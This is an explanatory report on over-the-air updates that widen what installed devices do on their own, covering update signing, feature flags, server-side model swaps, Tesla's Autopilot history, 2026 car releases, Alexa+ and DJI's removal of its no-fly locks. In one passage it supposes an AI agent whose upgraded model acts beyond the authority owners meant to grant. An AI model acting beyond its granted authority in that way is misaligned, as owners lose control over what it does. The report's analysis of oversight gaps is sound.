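# Over-the-air updates that expand what installed devices can do on their own

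## How can an update give an installed device new powers?

An over-the-air update is a change to a device's software or settings that its maker delivers over a wireless connection. Phones, cars, thermostats, drones and robots all receive such updates. Most updates close security holes or correct faults. Others add functions, and some let the device do things on its own that it could not do, or was not permitted to do, when its owner bought it. This last kind of change is a capability expansion. It may give the device new tasks, let it work in new conditions, reduce the supervision it needs, or give it access to more data, sensors or controls.

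Cars made the practice familiar. Axios' *The hidden risks of remote software updates* (2018) described cars "becoming more automated overnight" and traced the practice to Tesla, which had sent remote updates to steering, braking and wipers since 2012 and later added driving functions such as automatic lane changes the same way. Axios warned of glitchy new software and of drivers who do not understand what their cars can now do. How serious these risks are depends partly on how an update reaches the device and who has a say in that process.

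### From the maker to the device

In *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) describe how firmware updates work on small connected devices such as sensors and appliances. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Phones and cars follow much the same steps, with more checks.

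An update starts as an image, the file that holds the new software. The maker's developers build the image and write a manifest, a short description of which devices the image fits, how new it is, where to fetch it and how to install it. They then sign the manifest by using a secret key to compute a short value from it, called the signature. A device with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if anybody has altered the manifest. The public key has to be in the device before the update arrives, and is usually installed at the factory.

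In this architecture, the developers cannot start an update themselves. They pass the image to a device operator, which runs the fleet from day to day and decides when to release it. Owners are separate from the operator and reach their devices through it, using a website or phone app. For a household product, the operator is usually the maker.

Someone then has to choose which devices get the update. In Uptane, an open standard for updating road vehicles, a server called the Director does this. A modern car contains many small computers, or control units, for brakes, locks and so on. The car sends the Director a signed list of the software on each unit. The Director compares this list with the car's record in the maker's private inventory database, works out which software images the car lacks and signs a set of instructions for that one vehicle. Uptane doesn't specify how to choose, so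 a maker may send a function to every car, to the cars in one country, or only to those whose owners have paid for it. A cautious maker will begin with a small group and widen it only if no serious problem appears, which engineers call staged release.

The car's main control unit fetches the instructions from the Director and a matching description from another server, the Image repository, which is run mostly by people rather than automated processes. It goes ahead with the update only if both carry valid signatures and agree on the file's length and its hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. An attacker who takes over one server therefore still needs the other. The car also checks that the image suits the hardware and that its release counter is no lower than the installed software's. Without the counter, an attacker could carry out a rollback attack, sending a genuine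 but outdated image to reopen a hole that the maker had closed.

The precautions are elaborate because the update channel is so powerful. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". The Automotive Grade Linux project, which develops a shared software base for cars, lists over-the-air updates among attackers' most common entry points.

A device has to keep working even if its battery dies during installation or the update file is bad. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes one method, which keeps two copies of the operating system in separate partitions, or slots. While the phone runs from slot A, a background program writes the new version into slot B, reads the whole slot back and compares it with the expected hash. It then marks slot B as the one to start next. Nothing changes for the user until the phone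 restarts. If the new version starts and passes an integrity check, the phone marks it as successful. If it fails to start after several attempts, the phone goes back to slot A, which the update did not change. In cars, Automotive Grade Linux similarly keeps both the current and the previous firmware in storage, and Uptane suggests waiting to install until the vehicle is parked and a backup exists.

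This kind of rollback restores a device when new software fails to run, but it doesn't help an owner whose new software runs and does something they never wanted. If the device checks for rollback attacks, the owner can't reinstall an older image either, because the check will reject it. Only the maker can then bring back the old behaviour, by releasing it again under a higher version number.

### What the signature proves

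A valid signature shows that the image came from somebody who holds the maker's key and that nobody has changed it since. This is very useful, but it provides no information about the device's owner.

Moran and colleagues list nine example decisions that a device has to make before it applies an update. They include whether to trust the author, whether the file is intact, whether it fits this device and whether it is older than the current software. The rest are practical, such as when to install the file and where to store it. None of the nine is about whether the owner agrees to what the software does, and Uptane's installation steps don't check this either.

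For small devices this is deliberate. Moran and colleagues expect them to update "without user involvement", since many have no screen to ask on and fixing security holes at scale depends on updates that need no human action. For other devices, such as laptops, they expect makers to consider the user's preferences and consent when deciding when to install an update. They also say that a user may sometimes need to confirm an installation for safety reasons.

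A signature also doesn't show that the software is safe. A device will install even an ill-conceived update if the maker has signed it, and Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package.

Engineers could require the owner's agreement with little new technology. Moran and colleagues give the example of equipment in critical infrastructure that rejects firmware unless both the author and the operator have signed it. Moran and Takayama (2026) propose something closer to an ordinary owner's consent in *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests*, an IETF draft still in progress in July 2026. The draft includes an optional condition that makes a device ask for authorisation before it installs anything, which can let a user decline. However, whoever writes the manifest decides whether to include that condition.

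### Three routes to a new power

New code, which the pipeline above delivers, gives an owner the most visible signs of a change. The version number changes, the device usually restarts, and the maker may publish release notes. But a version number only shows that something changed. The fullest record of what a car is running is in the maker's database, which the owner can't access.

A maker can also ship the code first and turn it on later with a feature flag, a remote setting that activates code already in the device. Windows 11 is one example. According to Microsoft's *Feature update to Windows 11, version 25H2 by using an enablement package*, monthly updates for the previous version, 24H2, installed the new functions of 25H2 on PCs in an "inactive and dormant" state. A small package that Microsoft likens to a "master switch" then turned them on with a single restart. Windows Update downloads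 and installs that package automatically. Poulsen (2025), a community manager at Microsoft, listed functions that had been behind a temporary control for commercial customers and that 25H2 turned on by default, including AI actions in the file manager and an agent in the Settings app. Microsoft planned to use the same method for version 26H2 (Notebookcheck, 2026).

Windows shows a new version name after the switch takes effect, but many flags leave no such sign. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, offers a service that changes an app's behaviour without a download, either for all users or for selected groups. Firebase's *Introducing Remote Config real-time updates* (2023) describes how a team can hide a new function behind a flag, release the app, and launch the function later, "independent from any app version". Two people with the same version of an app can therefore have different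 functions, and neither can tell from the version number.

Android has flags in the operating system itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Config Infrastructure* gives as one reason that work from the Android 15 period can reach Android 14 devices "even before OTAs", meaning before a full system update. Developers decide in advance how much control they keep by choosing each flag's type. The project's *Determine flag usage and type* explains that only a read-write flag can change while the software is running, so a function turned off by a read-only flag stays off until new code arrives.

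Flags can turn on hardware as well as code. A maker may install a camera, a radio or a stronger motor at the factory, leave it disabled, and enable it years after the sale.

In a server-side change, the maker alters software or an AI model on its own computers, and a device that relies on those computers behaves differently although nobody has installed anything on it. This route leaves the least evidence, because the owner can see only the changed behaviour. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models for robots increasingly run on the provider's infrastructure. Providers retire and replace those models on their own schedules, so the model behind a stable name can change without anybody breaking a promise. Qin and colleagues knew of no documented robotics incident of this kind, but they found that a swap can be hard to detect from outside. Two leading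 models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave matching answers on all 24 items of their test. They concede that a richer test might have told the two apart, but the owner of a household robot normally has no test. A pinned version would help, meaning a fixed model or software version that a customer keeps until choosing to move.

### What counts as a capability expansion

An update can widen what a device does on its own along four dimensions, and one release may move several of them at once.

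- Tasks. The device does something it did not do before, as when a robot mower starts to patrol the garden at night.
- Conditions of use. The device does the same thing in more places, at higher speeds, in worse weather or for longer.
- Supervision required. A person has to watch, confirm or correct the device less often.
- Access. The device gains data, sensors or controls. A voice assistant that could read a calendar can now unlock the front door.

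Most of the argument about cars is about supervision. In driver assistance, the person must supervise at all times, even when the car is steering and braking. In automated driving, the system drives unsupervised within set conditions, such as certain roads or speeds. An update that takes a car from driver assistance to automated driving changes who is responsible for watching the road, which is a much bigger step than adding a function within either category.

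It also helps to keep competence apart from authority. Competence is what a system is able to do, and authority is what somebody has permitted it to do. They can move separately. A household robot may learn to open cabinets without anyone having agreed that it should, and a drone may have been able all along to fly over a place that its software put off limits. Qin and colleagues observe that people grant authority once, at deployment, with the abilities of that day in mind, and that a system which keeps improving outgrows the grant. (They would let authority widen only through an act that the operator signs.)

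A car needs permission from the government as well as from its owner, and governments give it in two main ways. Under type approval, a regulator approves a vehicle design before anyone may sell or use it. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the rules and the regulator acts afterwards. When an update changes a car, the question under type approval is whether the old approval still covers it, and under self-certification whether the maker's declaration is still true.

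A bug fix makes a device do what its maker had already said it would do, so it doesn't count as a new competence or a new authority. If an update makes emergency braking stop for pedestrians it used to miss, the car is more capable but does only what its owner already expected. A rough test is whether an owner who knew the manual well at purchase would be surprised by what the device now does on its own. This test gives the wrong answer when the manual was vague or promised too much.

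### How silent an update can be

A silent update is one whose effect on the device's powers nobody puts clearly to the people affected before it takes effect. Silence comes in degrees:

1. No notice. The device changes and nobody tells the owner.
2. Notice afterwards. The owner learns of the new power once it is active.
3. Notice before. The owner learns of it in advance but has no choice.
4. A way to opt out. The new power arrives unless the owner refuses it.
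5. Opting in. The new power stays off until the owner turns it on.

Android's seamless updates give users little notice. They run in the background, and the Android Open Source Project acknowledges that users "might not know an update is in progress". After the restart, the phone's software can show a message about the new version, but Google's own software typically does not. If a user sees no prompt to restart, the update still takes effect at the next restart. Most of these updates probably don't expand what the phone can do in any important way, but the phone would not notify its owner any sooner about one that did.

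Axios reported that Tesla's customers received detailed release notes for every update and could watch videos or visit a shop to learn how new functions worked, all of it optional. Some experts wanted a short check by a dealership technician and a compulsory tutorial before the car would activate more advanced driving software. That would go beyond the fifth step, because the driver would have to learn something as well as press a button. The authorisation condition in Moran and Takayama's draft would put a device on the fourth step if the device's maker chose to use the condition that way.

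The steps measure when the owner is told and what the owner can do about it, but not how clear the message is. An update is still effectively silent if the advance notice mentions only "improvements" or the opt-out doesn't name the new power. Fresh consent is a new, specific agreement to the added power, separate from the one given at purchase or setup. It requires both a real choice and a plain description of what the device will do.

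### Five hard cases

The definitions work easily on a new self-parking function, and less easily on the following updates.

| Update | What widens | Competence | Authority | Capability expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger map for hands-free driving | Conditions: more roads | Rises somewhat, since the car now has data for those roads | Widens | Yes |
| A weaker driver-attention check | Supervision: the driver can look away for longer | Unchanged | Widens | Yes, unless the old check was faulty |
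| A removed flight restriction | Conditions: more places | Unchanged | The maker's lock goes, though the law may still forbid the flight | Yes |
| A better model under an unchanged name | Tasks, and often supervision in practice | Rises | Unchanged on paper | Yes, if the device now finishes alone what used to need a person |
| A security patch that also adds a feature | Whatever the feature touches | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature | The patch is not; the feature may be |

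Even a map update, which looks the most harmless, can give a car new powers without any change to its driving software. Axios counted the occasional map update among the few things that changed in an ordinary car after it left the dealer. Adding a street to a navigation map only gives the driver information. But some maps mark where the car may steer while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and enlarging one of these maps allows the car to do so in more places.

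Changes to the attention check are harder to classify. If the camera misreads drivers in sunglasses and alerts people who are watching the road, correcting that is a bug fix. Letting every driver look away for ten seconds instead of five is an expansion, but a maker could truthfully describe either change as a reduction in alerts. To tell them apart, you would have to know how the check responds to a driver who really is distracted, and release notes seldom include that.

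People will probably disagree most about updates that bring a better model. The device's permissions have not changed, and someone who bought an assistant presumably wanted it to be good. That reasoning seems right for a model that writes tidier summaries, but it is less convincing where the old model's failures limited what the device did. Suppose an AI agent has had permission to send email and spend money since setup, but used to stall halfway through a long task and hand it back to its owner. The owner was relying on that weakness, perhaps without noticing. A stronger model removes the pause without changing any permission screen, and a server-side change can do this overnight.

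The mixed patch is a problem because it puts security fixes and new features in one package. In *Windows 11, version 26H1* (2026), Microsoft promises monthly updates for "security, quality, and new features", and the 25H2 functions reached PCs in a monthly update of this kind. Moran and Takayama's draft lets a maker give each update a priority number, with one range for urgent security fixes, another for bug fixes and another for added features. A device could then install the security fix at once and ask its owner about the feature. This works only if the maker ships the two separately, because an owner who declines a combined package also leaves the security hole open.

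## What happened when cars gained driving functions after they were sold?

The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance functions that the company released a year after it began installing the hardware for them. In October 2014 Tesla started building its Model S saloon with a forward radar, a camera, 12 ultrasonic sensors and brakes that a computer could operate, as Bowers (2015) reported in *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*. On 14 October 2015 it released version 7.0 of the car's software to as many as 60,000 owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The update let cars with the sensors steer within a motorway lane, adjust their speed to the traffic, and change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator.

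Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had announced the release on Twitter three days earlier. Fortune (2015) reported that selected owners had by then been testing it for weeks. This was a form of staged release, although owners picked as testers probably pay more attention to their cars than most owners do.

### What Tesla told owners

In its announcement, which Electronic Specifier reprinted, Tesla wrote that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". It also compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use when conditions are clear. CarShowroom's *Tesla Model S 7.0 Software Update Released* (2015) mentioned that Autosteer, which steers the car, was still a beta, or trial, version.

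Tesla was stricter in the owner's manual, where it wrote that Autosteer was only for highways with entry and exit ramps and that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions.

Tesla's software allowed much more than its manual did. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, separated Tesla's "hard" constraints, which the car enforced, from its "soft" ones, which were only advice. The seat belt requirement was a hard constraint, because Autopilot would not start unless the driver wore one. Road type was a soft constraint, because Autosteer was available wherever cruise control was on and the car could detect lane markings, including on a great many roads where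 Tesla had told people not to use it.

### Misuse and the first restrictions

Soon after Tesla launched Autopilot, some owners posted videos of themselves using it in potentially dangerous situations, some of them in residential areas, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autopilot system restricted in residential areas*. Critics argued that Tesla had launched the function too early, according to *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune. In January 2016, less than three months after the launch, Tesla responded with version 7.1, which restricted Autosteer on residential roads and on roads without a centre divider.

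The European edition of Tesla's *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016) describes a speed cap for Autosteer on restricted roads. Autosteer still worked there, but the car would go no faster than the speed limit plus 10 km/h (5 mph in the American edition). An owner could still let the car steer itself down a residential street, even slightly above the speed limit. The Independent's *Tesla Autopilot receives latest upgrade* therefore overstated the change when it said that the new version "prevents the self-driving mode being applied in inappropriate circumstances".

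Version 7.1 also let the cars back themselves into perpendicular parking spaces and helped them keep to their lane better past highway exits and where the markings had faded. A function called Summon let a car drive itself in or out of a parking space on private property with nobody inside, which Autoblog (2016) described as a first for privately owned Teslas. The car could open the garage door as it approached and close it after leaving.

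Owners could refuse only some of the changes. Tesla left the garage function off until the owner turned it on, but it removed the setting for locking the doors when the car drives away and left the locking permanently on. The speed cap also applied to everyone. Tesla introduced the release as one that "expanded and improved Autopilot functionality" and listed the new restriction among the improvements, so an owner who skimmed the notes could easily have missed that the company was now worried about how people were using Autosteer.

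### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running software version 7.1 with Autopilot on struck the trailer of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither it nor its 40-year-old driver had braked. It passed under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof, and the driver died.

The NTSB reconstructed the trip from the car's records. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The display showed seven messages to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. Touching the wheel reset the warning sequence, and the driver could do this as often as he liked. His last action, nearly two minutes before the impact, was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph.

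The speed cap in version 7.1 made no difference here. Tesla's software classed the highway as a preferred road because it had four lanes and a grass median, and would have allowed up to 90 mph, although the speed limit was 65 mph. But the highway also had junctions and private driveways, so Autosteer should not have been used there under the manual's guidance. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's emergency braking to recognise a vehicle crossing its path. US regulators asked a dozen other carmakers and several suppliers, and none had an emergency braking system through model year 2016 that was designed to brake for crossing traffic.

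The NTSB listed the probable causes as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The investigators couldn't establish why he wasn't paying attention. They concluded that he either didn't know of the manual's guidance or didn't follow it, and that the written warnings had failed in either case.

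The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had been less critical. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed an inquiry into 43,781 Teslas in January 2017 and reported no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking. The two agencies agreed that the car had worked as Tesla designed it, but differed on whether a design that depends on an attentive driver, and checks so loosely for one, is part of the problem. The evidence of the 25 seconds supports the NTSB's view that it is.

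Tesla changed Autopilot's checks for hands on the wheel with another update, version 8, which it sent to the whole fleet on 23 September 2016. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after three minutes without hands on the wheel if the car was following another, and after two if the road ahead was clear. Under version 7.1, the wait had been between one and five minutes. A driver who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. The new intervals were still much longer than the 15 seconds set by a UN regulation due to take effect in 2018. The NTSB also noted that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

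The crash is only limited evidence about updates in particular. The driver bought his car new in 2015, so Autopilot may have arrived by update or may already have been installed when he collected the car. The NTSB focused on five safety issues, none of which was how the function was delivered, and a car that left the factory with version 7.1 could have crashed in the same way. Delivery by update mattered mostly for scale, because Tesla could put a trial version of a steering system into tens of thousands of cars within days. It then learned from its customers' driving what the limits should have been.

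### Three releases from 2026

Other carmakers now add driving functions in the same way, usually with tighter conditions. In June 2026 the American company Lucid added hands-free driving to its Gravity SUV (InsideEVs, *The Lucid Gravity's Latest Update Brings Hands-Free Driving And Google Maps Information*, 2026). The function is for highways, and Lucid released it to cars in North America (Indian Autos Blog, *Lucid Gravity Gets Hands-Free Driving via OTA Update*, 2026).

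Lotus sent an update to its two electric models, the Eletre and the Emeya, across Europe in August 2026. Most owners got artificial engine sound, saved settings and better detection of insulation faults. Only some Eletre owners in Germany received Hyper Pilot, which keeps the car in its lane, adjusts its speed and helps it overtake under the driver's supervision. According to *Lotus Rolls Out Major Eletre and Emeya Software Update Across Europe* (Orwell, 2026), the car must have a data connection and two optional packages, one of them a set of laser sensors. The driver must also be following a route in the built-in navigation, on approved stretches of four motorways between Frankfurt, Stuttgart and Munich. These conditions probably leave few cars eligible.

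Unlike Tesla in 2015, Lotus enforces a limit on the types of road where the driving functions work. The driver remains responsible at all times, which is not clear from Hyde's (2026) headline, *Forget simplifying! Lotus Eletre and Emeya EVs can now drive themselves*.

According to its instructions, Lotus also requires owners to read and accept the release notes and terms of service, in the car or in the phone app, before installation starts. Many makers ask for less, but a single acceptance covers the whole package, including insulation-fault detection. Lotus has also introduced automatic night-time updates for the Eletre, which are convenient but probably don't encourage owners to read the notes closely.

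In the August package, Lotus also adjusted the Eletre's fatigue and distraction alerts to produce fewer false alarms, and said that this did not reduce their safety performance. If that is right, the change is a bug fix, but it arrived with a function that depends on those alerts.

BMW's release is by far the largest by number of cars. Dnistran reports in *BMW Cars In The U.S. Will Soon Stop At Red Lights* that from December 2026 the company is sending new software to about 16 million cars in 88 countries, with five new features and improvements to 19 existing ones. Most of these concern areas such as navigation, charging and entertainment. Only US cars with both the latest operating system, called X, and the optional Highway & Commuting Assistant get the new driving function. These cars will brake to a standstill at a red light. When it turns green, they will either set off by themselves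 or prompt the driver to continue.

Dnistran doesn't say how many cars these are. They include the new iX3 and iX5, and the total must be a small fraction of 16 million, because it excludes cars with older operating systems, cars in other countries and cars without the option. BMW already offered the function in Germany and elsewhere. The American driver's role changes quite a lot in December, from seeing the red light and braking to noticing if the car has failed to do so. Dnistran mentions no lesson or separate agreement beforehand.

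### Permission to look away

These releases all added functions to the car, but in late 2025 Tesla widened a car's autonomy by requiring less of the driver. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching the road. At the annual shareholder meeting in November, Musk complained that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and predicted that Tesla would allow texting within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics.

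On 4 December an owner posted on X that Tesla's newest software no longer showed a warning when he used his phone, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk claims new Tesla software permits texting while driving* (2025). When a user asked whether texting was now possible, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," and did not explain further. Rogelberg (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* that texting while driving is illegal in every US state but Montana. In the Model Y manual, Tesla still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, its more basic system. Tesla had also just begun a 30-day free trial of Full Self-Driving in North America, so some of the drivers with the relaxed phone check were probably new to the system.

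Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, told Rogelberg that permission to text matters because makers assess such a system together with a driver who is watching. Once the driver is allowed to text, she argued, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". A good record under strict checks is therefore poor evidence for relaxing them, because the checks may have contributed to the record.

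By August 2026 some owners were using the system for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but they were still legally responsible for all of them. NBC News then found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, and 13 citations issued to California drivers. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told the broadcaster that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes how owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary what regulators intended to do. He also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", because it suggests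 turning the system on when they are least fit to supervise it.

The videos show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is or whether the relaxed phone check caused it. Only 17 of the 43 dated from 2026, so most were probably online before the check changed. The sleeping owner's remark suggests instead that people watch less as the car gets better. If so, the check on the driver should become stronger as the driving improves, but Tesla relaxed it in December 2025. In the Netherlands, whose regulator approved the system in April 2026, drivers have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on, much as some experts had proposed to Axios in 2018.

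### Do added functions make older cars safer?

Carmakers defend these updates on safety grounds. In its 2015 announcement, Tesla gave safer roads as one purpose of Autopilot, and Lotus's chief executive, Qingfeng Feng, included safety among the benefits of the August update. They argue that cars used to be at their safest when they left the factory, whereas a car that receives updates can become safer for as long as its maker supports it. An update also saves the owner a trip to the dealer, so more cars get the repair.

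Part of this is well supported. With version 8, Tesla tightened its checks on drivers across the fleet four and a half months after the Williston crash, and the evidence for this comes from the NTSB rather than Tesla. No dealer network could have refitted so many cars so quickly. However, version 8 and the speed cap before it both repaired a function that Tesla had added to cars on the road. They show that updates can correct mistakes quickly, including mistakes that earlier updates spread. Axios noted that updates have also sometimes accidentally disabled other systems in the car.

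The NTSB distinguished safety systems, such as emergency braking, which act briefly when a crash is near, from convenience systems, such as Autosteer, which take over part of the driving for long periods. There is some independent evidence for emergency braking. In NHTSA's track tests, the Model S avoided a crash in most rear-end scenarios, though not when a vehicle crossed its path. These results support sending better emergency braking to older cars, but they don't support sending Autosteer, which can make a crash less likely by steering steadily but more likely by letting the driver's attention drift.

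Most of the data on these driving functions come from the companies that sell them. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's records because nobody else had a tool that could read them. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator reviewed Full Self-Driving for eighteen months, but the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request. In November 2026, Musk claimed that the system "enables safer mobility" for older people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasted this claim with Tesla's fine print, which requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to keep watching the road. Supervising the system may be hardest for the people who would benefit most from it.

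Tesla also has a financial stake in the answer. Musk's pay package, potentially worth $1 trillion, includes a target of 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions. These incentives are a good reason to want figures from another source, though they don't make Tesla's wrong.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile with a function switched on and off, on similar roads and with similar drivers. They would also need to repeat the comparison after each large update or change to the driver checks. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report the necessary data on incidents, crashes and miles traveled with these systems on, in a standard format.

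## What happened when home devices, drones and wearables gained functions after they were sold?

Outside cars, most of the updates that have angered owners let a device listen, watch or advertise, and far fewer let it act. A speaker that starts listening for smoke alarms gains access to data, which can be serious, but its owner still makes every decision, whereas one that can book a plumber may commit its owner's money. Only updates that let a device act fully count as expanding what it can do on its own. The clearest examples are Amazon's switch of its customers to the assistant Alexa+ and the drone maker DJI's removal of its flight locks.

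### Devices that gained the power to act

Amazon's Echo speakers use an assistant called Alexa to answer spoken requests. In 2025 Amazon began offering a replacement, Alexa+, which runs on large language models from Amazon and Anthropic. At first owners had to ask for it, and Amazon (2026) says tens of millions joined the trial. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that at the end of December 2025 Amazon emailed members of Prime, its paid membership scheme, to say that their Echo devices would move to Alexa+ and that the upgrade "won't require any action from you".

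Alexa+ can order takeaway, reserve a restaurant table, book a ride and arrange home repairs. It can also work with cameras from Amazon's Ring to alert the household to unusual patterns. In July 2026 Amazon was adding more control of smart-home devices, more outside services and more ways to pay, according to Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update that makes your smart home*. Most of these changes are made on Amazon's servers, because the language models run there. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* cites Amazon's figure that 97% of its devices support Alexa+, so few devices were too old for the switch.

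*Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) described customers whom the switch caught off guard. The headline is slightly overstated, because VICE quoted a message that appeared on Echo devices beforehand. In it, Amazon promised a "new, conversational, and more delightful experience" and explained that owners could switch back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", but gave them no way to decline in advance. Amazon also did not mention ordering, booking or paying in the text that VICE quoted, so even a careful reader might not have guessed that the more conversational assistant could also hire a plumber.

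EMARKETER noted that owners complained about the sudden change of voice, unsolicited responses and a sense that the device was monitoring them. Ticong also reported complaints about consent, opt-out controls and performance. None of these complaints was about the purchasing or booking functions. Those functions may work well, or few of the people who complained may have tried them. People also probably judge an assistant mainly by what they hear, and would notice a new voice much more easily than a new function.

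In February 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ free for Prime members and set a price of $19.99 a month for non-members who wanted the full version. Owners could still return to the old Alexa in the first weeks of the automatic switch, when TechRadar published *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. In its description of the service, revised in September, Amazon tells Prime members they can start by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+", but doesn't mention that it switched some of them automatically. PiunikaWeb attributed the switch to weak demand, which is hard to reconcile with the tens of millions of people who had volunteered, unless they were a small share of all Alexa users. EMARKETER pointed to another motive, that Alexa+ is Amazon's hub for advertising on connected devices.

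DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, used to program its drones not to enter certain areas, a practice known as geofencing. An update to the apps that pilots fly with removed this restriction in the United States without giving the drones any new skill. From 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map of the country with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, and relabelled its no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* lists airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House among them. Pilots who approach one now get an alert that they can bypass, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025). DJI (2025) presented the change as a follow-up to similar ones in the European Union the year before.

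In the NTSB's terms, DJI turned a hard constraint into a soft one. The drone no longer stops a pilot from flying it into a restricted zone, but the pilot still has to send it there, so the drone makes no more decisions than it did before. Tesla had done the opposite with Autosteer in 2016, turning a soft constraint into a hard one.

There is a reasonable case for DJI's decision, since a manufacturer's map is not the law and a lock also stops pilots who have permission to fly. DJI linked the change to the aims of Remote ID, the American system in which drones broadcast their identity and position so that the authorities can trace pilots who break the rules. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) summed up the result as full responsibility for the operator. The objection is that a warning, unlike a lock, doesn't stop a pilot who ignores it. The Droning Company cited a collision in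 the same period between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft, and wondered whether some pilots can follow the rules. One collision can't show what effect the update had, but it does show that other people, such as the crews of nearby aircraft, bear the risk. The lock had mostly protected them, and although DJI was open with its pilots, these other people had no say in its removal.

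A household robot would fit the subject better than a speaker or a drone because it can move around a home and handle objects in it. Qin and colleagues knew of no documented robotics incident involving a hidden model swap. This is weak evidence of safety, because such swaps are hard to detect and are only one kind of update.

### Devices that gained the power to listen or watch

Google's Nest Secure is a home alarm system with a keypad called the Nest Guard. In February 2019, Google announced that owners could now talk to its voice assistant through the keypad. The new software used a microphone that had been in the keypad from the start. The Washington Post reported that Google had not listed the microphone in the product's specifications, although the system had been on sale for 18 months.

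Google left the microphone in Nest Secure off by default. In a post that Sophos reproduced, Google said that the microphone had not been used until then and that owners could switch it on or off in the app. It called the omission from the specifications "an error on our part". HotHardware's *Google Put A Microphone In Nest Secure And Didn't Bother Telling Anyone* confirmed that Google had added the microphone to the published specifications. Tom's Hardware objected that only Google could verify that the microphone had stayed off. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, asked the Federal Trade Commission to seek to separate Nest from Google and to make Google give up any wrongfully obtained data, according to Fortune (2019).

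Google introduced the assistant well, because it stayed off until the owner chose to turn it on. People were angry that Google hadn't told them earlier that the alarm contained a microphone. They had put one in their homes without knowing it, and when Google offered the opt-in 18 months later, it was too late for them to buy a different alarm instead.

Google had included the microphone so that it could later add functions such as detecting the sound of breaking glass. In 2020 it sold a similar function for its speakers through a subscription called Nest Aware. The speaker listens for critical sounds and sends an alert to the owner's phone. Speakers normally respond only to a wake phrase such as "Hey, Google", but that August people who had never subscribed began to receive alerts. One was cooking when he got an alert on his phone that his smoke alarm was going off. Others got alerts for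 breaking glass, an air compressor and popped bubble wrap, according to The Independent's *Google accidentally enables Home smart speakers to listen in*.

Google blamed a recent software update, which it said had affected only some of its Home, Home Mini and Home Max speakers. It sent out a fix that automatically turned the function off on speakers outside the subscription (SiliconANGLE, 2020; Threatpost). The man with the smoke alarm was pleased, since the mistake had made his "dumb smoke detectors smart". But he and the others found out only because the function sends alerts, and without them the speakers would probably have gone on listening for longer.

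Ring, which makes doorbells and security cameras, deliberately added a function called Search Party, announced in late 2025, that uses AI to look for lost dogs through a neighbourhood's outdoor cameras. The function is on by default. To turn it off, owners have to find the right page in the app's Control Center and disable the search for each camera, according to instructions passed on by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Ring hasn't made clear how it delivered the function, but a search across many households' cameras presumably depends heavily on Ring's servers.

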